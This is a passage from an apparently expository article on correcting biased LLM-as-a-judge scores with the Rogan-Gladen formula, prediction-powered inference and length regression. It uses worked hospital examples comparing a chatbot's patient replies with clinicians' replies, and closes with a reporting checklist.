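For an imperfect judge that does better than chance, the divisor lies between 0 and 1, so applying the same correction to both sources always widens the gap between them. The correction cannot detect that the judge favours one source, because it assumes that the judge treats both alike.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The correction increased the error, and the interval excluded the true difference.

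Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, between the sources before sharing error rates. A small difference in J is not enough to justify sharing, though a large one is a clear warning against it. In the invented case, J is 0.55 for the model and 0.65 for the clinicians. The difference looks small because the judge's higher sensitivity for the model partly offsets its lower specificity. An evaluator should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

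Error rates measured on model text may not hold for human text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raised similar points. Its rated sample gave a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, but included no pairs of two human reviewers. The researchers assumed that the same rates held for such pairs, which they called "plausible but untested". A hospital would make the same assumption if it measured its judge's error rates on a chatbot's replies and then used them to correct clinicians' scores.

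Error rates also differ between criteria. A judge's specificity for "asks a question", for example, cannot be used to estimate its specificity for "dismisses the patient's worry". *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

### Correcting an average rating

The Rogan-Gladen formula needs yes-or-no verdicts. For ratings on a scale, prediction-powered inference is simpler. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine a small human-labelled sample with many machine predictions. The evaluator takes the judge's average on all replies and adds the average amount by which human raters differ from the judge:

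corrected average = judge's average on all replies + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the rated sample

If the judge scores *n* replies and people rate a random *m*, the variance is approximately

variance = Var(judge's ratings) / *n* + Var(human rating − judge's rating) / *m*

This treats the two samples as separate, which is close enough when the rated sample is a small part of the whole. Another hypothetical example uses empathy ratings from 1 to 5.

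| | Model's replies | Clinicians' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average on 1,000 replies | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Human minus judge, on 100 rated replies | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Corrected average | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The correction turns the model's 0.4-point lead into a 0.2-point lead for the clinicians. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6 for the judge's ratings and 0.7 for the differences. The variance for each source is then 0.36 / 1,000 + 0.49 / 100, or 0.0053, and the 95% margin on the gap between sources is just over 0.20. The clinicians' lead is slightly smaller than this margin, so the interval includes zero.

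Almost all of that margin comes from the 100 human ratings. An evaluator who subtracted the average error and then treated the 1,000 adjusted scores as human ones would report a margin of 0.05. Arawjo warns against this because it ignores the uncertainty in the correction.

Using the judge can also make the estimate less precise. If the human-minus-judge differences vary more than the human ratings do, the 100 human ratings are better on their own. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

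corrected average = human average on the rated sample + λ × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on the rated sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator estimates the weight that makes the variance smallest. The gain depends on *r*, the correlation between the judge's and the human ratings. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human ratings that would be equally precise without the judge:

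effective ratings = *m* / (1 − *r*² × (1 − *m* / *n*))

If humans rate 100 of 1,000 replies from each source and *r*² is 0.40, the effective sample size is 156, so the judge adds as much precision as 56 more human ratings per source. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge was worth its cost when *r*² was about 0.4 or higher and was nearly useless below 0.2.

Scores that agree well with human raters can still need correction. Arawjo had a jury of six language models score 860 student essays on four topics. The jury's average scores agreed well with those of trained raters on a small sample (weighted kappa 0.66). Standard tests on the jury's scores found significant differences between topics, but the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The jury had scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low, on a five-point scale. Correcting the scores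 with 30 human-rated essays per topic removed the false finding.

In the simulations of rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that when a judge's scores have little random error, even a small bias can produce a statistically significant result that looks like a real difference.

### Which correction to use

Prediction-powered inference also works for pass rates, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. The next table reuses the invented pass rates of 80% and 55%. In this hypothetical example, the judge scored 1,000 replies from each source, clinicians and the judge both rated a further 200 chosen at random, and those 200 happen to be representative of the rest.

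| Method | Estimated gap, in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rates | 25.0 | ±4.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | 41.7 | ±8.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 11.2 | ±13.2 |
| The 200 human ratings alone | 11.2 | ±9.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 11.2 | ±8.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 11.2 | ±7.5 |

The two wrong estimates look trustworthy because their margins of error are fairly small. The Rogan-Gladen correction with separate rates gives the right gap but is less precise than using human ratings alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can be more precise than human ratings alone, even with unlimited judge scores. If both are 0.90, the correction is more precise only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges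 they tested on people's votes between chatbots was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per pair, as the human sample. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method. But the human sample alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak did not improve precision.

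The Rogan-Gladen correction's one real advantage is that it still works when a hospital has deliberately added poor replies to its rated sample. Suppose half of the rated model replies deserve to fail, compared with 27% of all model replies. On that sample the judge passes 67.5% and the clinicians 50%, a difference of 17.5 points. Subtracting that difference from the judge's overall 80% gives 62.5%, which is about ten points too low. Rogan-Gladen still gives 73%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how many poor replies the sample contains.

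The judge's measured sensitivity and specificity depend on how hard the test replies are. If the added failures are blatant, the judge's specificity will look too high and the Rogan-Gladen result will be wrong. A random sample of each source's replies avoids both problems, and the hospital can keep its difficult cases for testing the judge. To combine the random sample with the difficult cases, it would have to record each reply's chance of selection and weight the ratings accordingly.

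### Adjusting for length

When a judge favours long replies, an evaluator can try to remove the effect with a regression, a formula fitted to the scores:

judge's score = *a* + *g* × (1 if the model wrote the reply, otherwise 0) + *c* × (length in hundreds of words)

Here *g* is the gap between sources at equal length, and *c* is the number of points associated with each extra 100 words. Suppose the model's replies average 150 words and the clinicians' average 50, the judge scores the model 0.6 points higher, and *c* is 0.4. The length adjustment removes 0.4 points, so *g* is 0.2.

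A well-known benchmark of chat assistants adopted a related adjustment in 2024. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the adjustment raised the correlation between the benchmark's rankings and rankings based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports the method for general chat, where the votes provided an outside check.

In patient communication, the extra words in a longer reply may explain something the patient needs to know. Holding length constant estimates how the model's nodule reply would score if it were as short as the clinician's. A reply that short would probably have to omit the definition of a nodule, so the adjustment would treat a real benefit as bias.

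Human ratings can separate the judge's bias from the credit that longer replies deserve. Suppose clinicians' ratings of the same replies rise by 0.3 points per 100 words because longer replies explain more. Only the remaining 0.1 of the judge's 0.4-point rise is bias, so the fair gap is 0.5 points rather than 0.2. In practice, the evaluator fits the regression to the judge's score minus the human rating, so *c* measures only the excess reward. If the judge penalizes length, *c* will be negative.

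*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length adjustment can also give a wrong estimate unless every source has written some short and some long replies. If no clinician writes more than 80 words and the model never writes fewer than 120, the regression can only extrapolate how each would score at the other's length. The paper suggests prompting the models for shorter or longer answers. A hospital could ask its model for 60-word replies and have clinicians judge whether anything important is missing.

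Prediction-powered inference can correct a length bias even when nobody has noticed it. Arawjo simulated a judge that favored longer feedback and used it to compare ordinary feedback with a shorter, plainer version whose true score was 1.5 points higher out of 25. The judge scored the plain version 0.08 points lower. After correction with 15 human ratings per version, the plain version scored 1.43 points higher (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The correction did not use any measurement of length.

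### Sending uncertain cases to clinicians

Li and colleagues suggest that automated judges handle routine scoring and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to human experts. This is sensible, but they do not test it, and its value depends on how the system chooses which cases to pass on.

Sending a clinician the verdicts in which the judge reports the least confidence may catch random errors, which tend to occur in close cases, but it is much less likely to catch bias. A judge that treats "I'm so sorry you're going through this" as proof of empathy is unlikely to report low confidence when the phrase appears. Consistency across repeated runs is no better a guide, because the judge is likely to repeat the same error.

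In the invented case, the judge makes about 145 errors on 1,000 model replies, and 109 of those errors are wrong passes. If clinicians can read 200 replies, a random selection would contain about 29 of the errors. Selecting the replies the judge scored least confidently is worthwhile only if it finds clearly more. It could find fewer if most wrong passes come from fluent, sympathetic replies that the judge scores confidently. The hospital can check this on its random rated sample by comparing the judge's error rate on the fifth of replies it scored least confidently with its error rate on the rest.

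Other signals do not depend on the judge's self-assessment. A hospital can send a clinician every reply on which unrelated judges disagree, every pair whose winner changes when the order is reversed, and every reply that may contain a dismissive remark or lack a required safety instruction. It should also send a random sample of replies, to catch errors that these signals miss.

Reviewing a sample of cases makes their scores more accurate but removes little of the bias in the average. If clinicians replace the judge's verdicts on a random 200 of the 1,000 replies, the pass rate falls only from 80% to about 78.5%, although the true rate is 73%. In Arawjo's simulations, mixing human scores into the judge's scores also still led to unreliable tests. Using the same 200 ratings for prediction-powered inference instead would, on average, remove the whole bias.

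This correction requires a random sample of replies. Clinicians who read only the difficult cases will disagree with the judge unusually often, so applying the average difference between their scores and the judge's to every reply would overcorrect. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most published versions of the method assume that earlier results do not influence which items people rate, although some recent ones relax this assumption. The simplest solution is to keep the random sample separate from the cases sent for review.

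### When a correction fails

**Small samples.** Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each source and reports no corrected statistics below 15. Those are minimums for the method to work properly, and a precise estimate usually takes many more. Specificity is the hardest figure to estimate because it depends only on the replies that deserve to fail. In the invented case, about 55 of 200 random model replies deserve to fail, so the specificity of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.73. Over that range, the model's corrected pass rate goes from 64% to 78%.

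The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero when the judge performs near chance. With a divisor of 0.1, a one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. In Fiedler's biology test, the divisor for Gemma's answers was 0.09, and with separate error rates the interval for the estimated gap ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which relies less on a weak judge, put the right model ahead, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true gap of 4.8. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a formula that gives a better result.

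**Drift after an update.** A correction can go wrong even when the judge improves. Suppose an update raises the judge's specificity for model replies from 0.60 to 0.75, and nobody notices. The judge now passes 76% of these replies instead of 80%. Correcting with the old specificity gives a pass rate of 65%, which is further from the true 73% than the uncorrected 76%. The hospital can fix this by running the updated judge on the replies that people have already rated. Small changes in the material can also matter. Li and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

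Every correction in this section moves the judge's scores closer to the clinicians' scores, so none of them removes a bias that the clinicians and the judge share, such as scoring stock phrases too highly.

Using other judges in place of people has the same weakness. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted each judge's results towards the consensus of ten judges, without human ratings. On 100 open-ended questions, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81 and greatly reduced the judges' tendency to overrate their own answers. The researchers warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for wordy answers, the method may reinforce it. A hospital comparing a chatbot with clinicians faces this risk if the judges share a preference for machine-written text.

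### What to report

Readers need enough detail to see how much of a result comes from the judge and how much from the correction. This list combines the checklists by Fiedler and Arawjo with points specific to patient communication.

| Disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact version, settings and full prompt, with the dates it ran | Error rates apply only to that setup |
| The rubric, the scoring format, and how ties or split verdicts count | Each can change the winner |
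| Who or what wrote the replies, including the model behind any edited drafts | Readers can check for self-preference |
| How the hospital chose the rated sample, and whether it tuned the judge on any of it | Prediction-powered inference needs a random, untouched sample |
| Who the raters were, whether they knew the source, how well they agreed, and how their ratings were combined | The correction can be no better than their ratings |
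| Sensitivity and specificity, or the average error, for each source and criterion, with intervals and counts | Readers can see whether the judge favours a source |
| Raw and corrected results for each source, the method used, and intervals that include the uncertainty in the correction | A large change shows how far the result depends on the human sample |
| Average length for each source, and results with and without any length adjustment | Readers can decide whether the extra words were useful |

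Some clinical papers already report part of this. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gives the dated version of GPT-5.1 used as judge, its temperature of 0.2 and its output limit. It also reports that an experienced clinician checked each judging task. Those tasks were mostly extraction, such as listing the diagnoses in an answer. A study of empathy would also need to report the judge's errors separately for clinicians and models.

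In the invented case, it would be fair to report that the judge passed 80% of the model's replies and 55% of the clinicians', and that the corrected figures are 73% and 62%. The corrected gap is 11 points (95% interval 4 to 19, by tuned prediction-powered inference). With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the interval would be −2 to 24, which includes zero. The hospital should therefore choose its method before seeing the results, and say so in the report.
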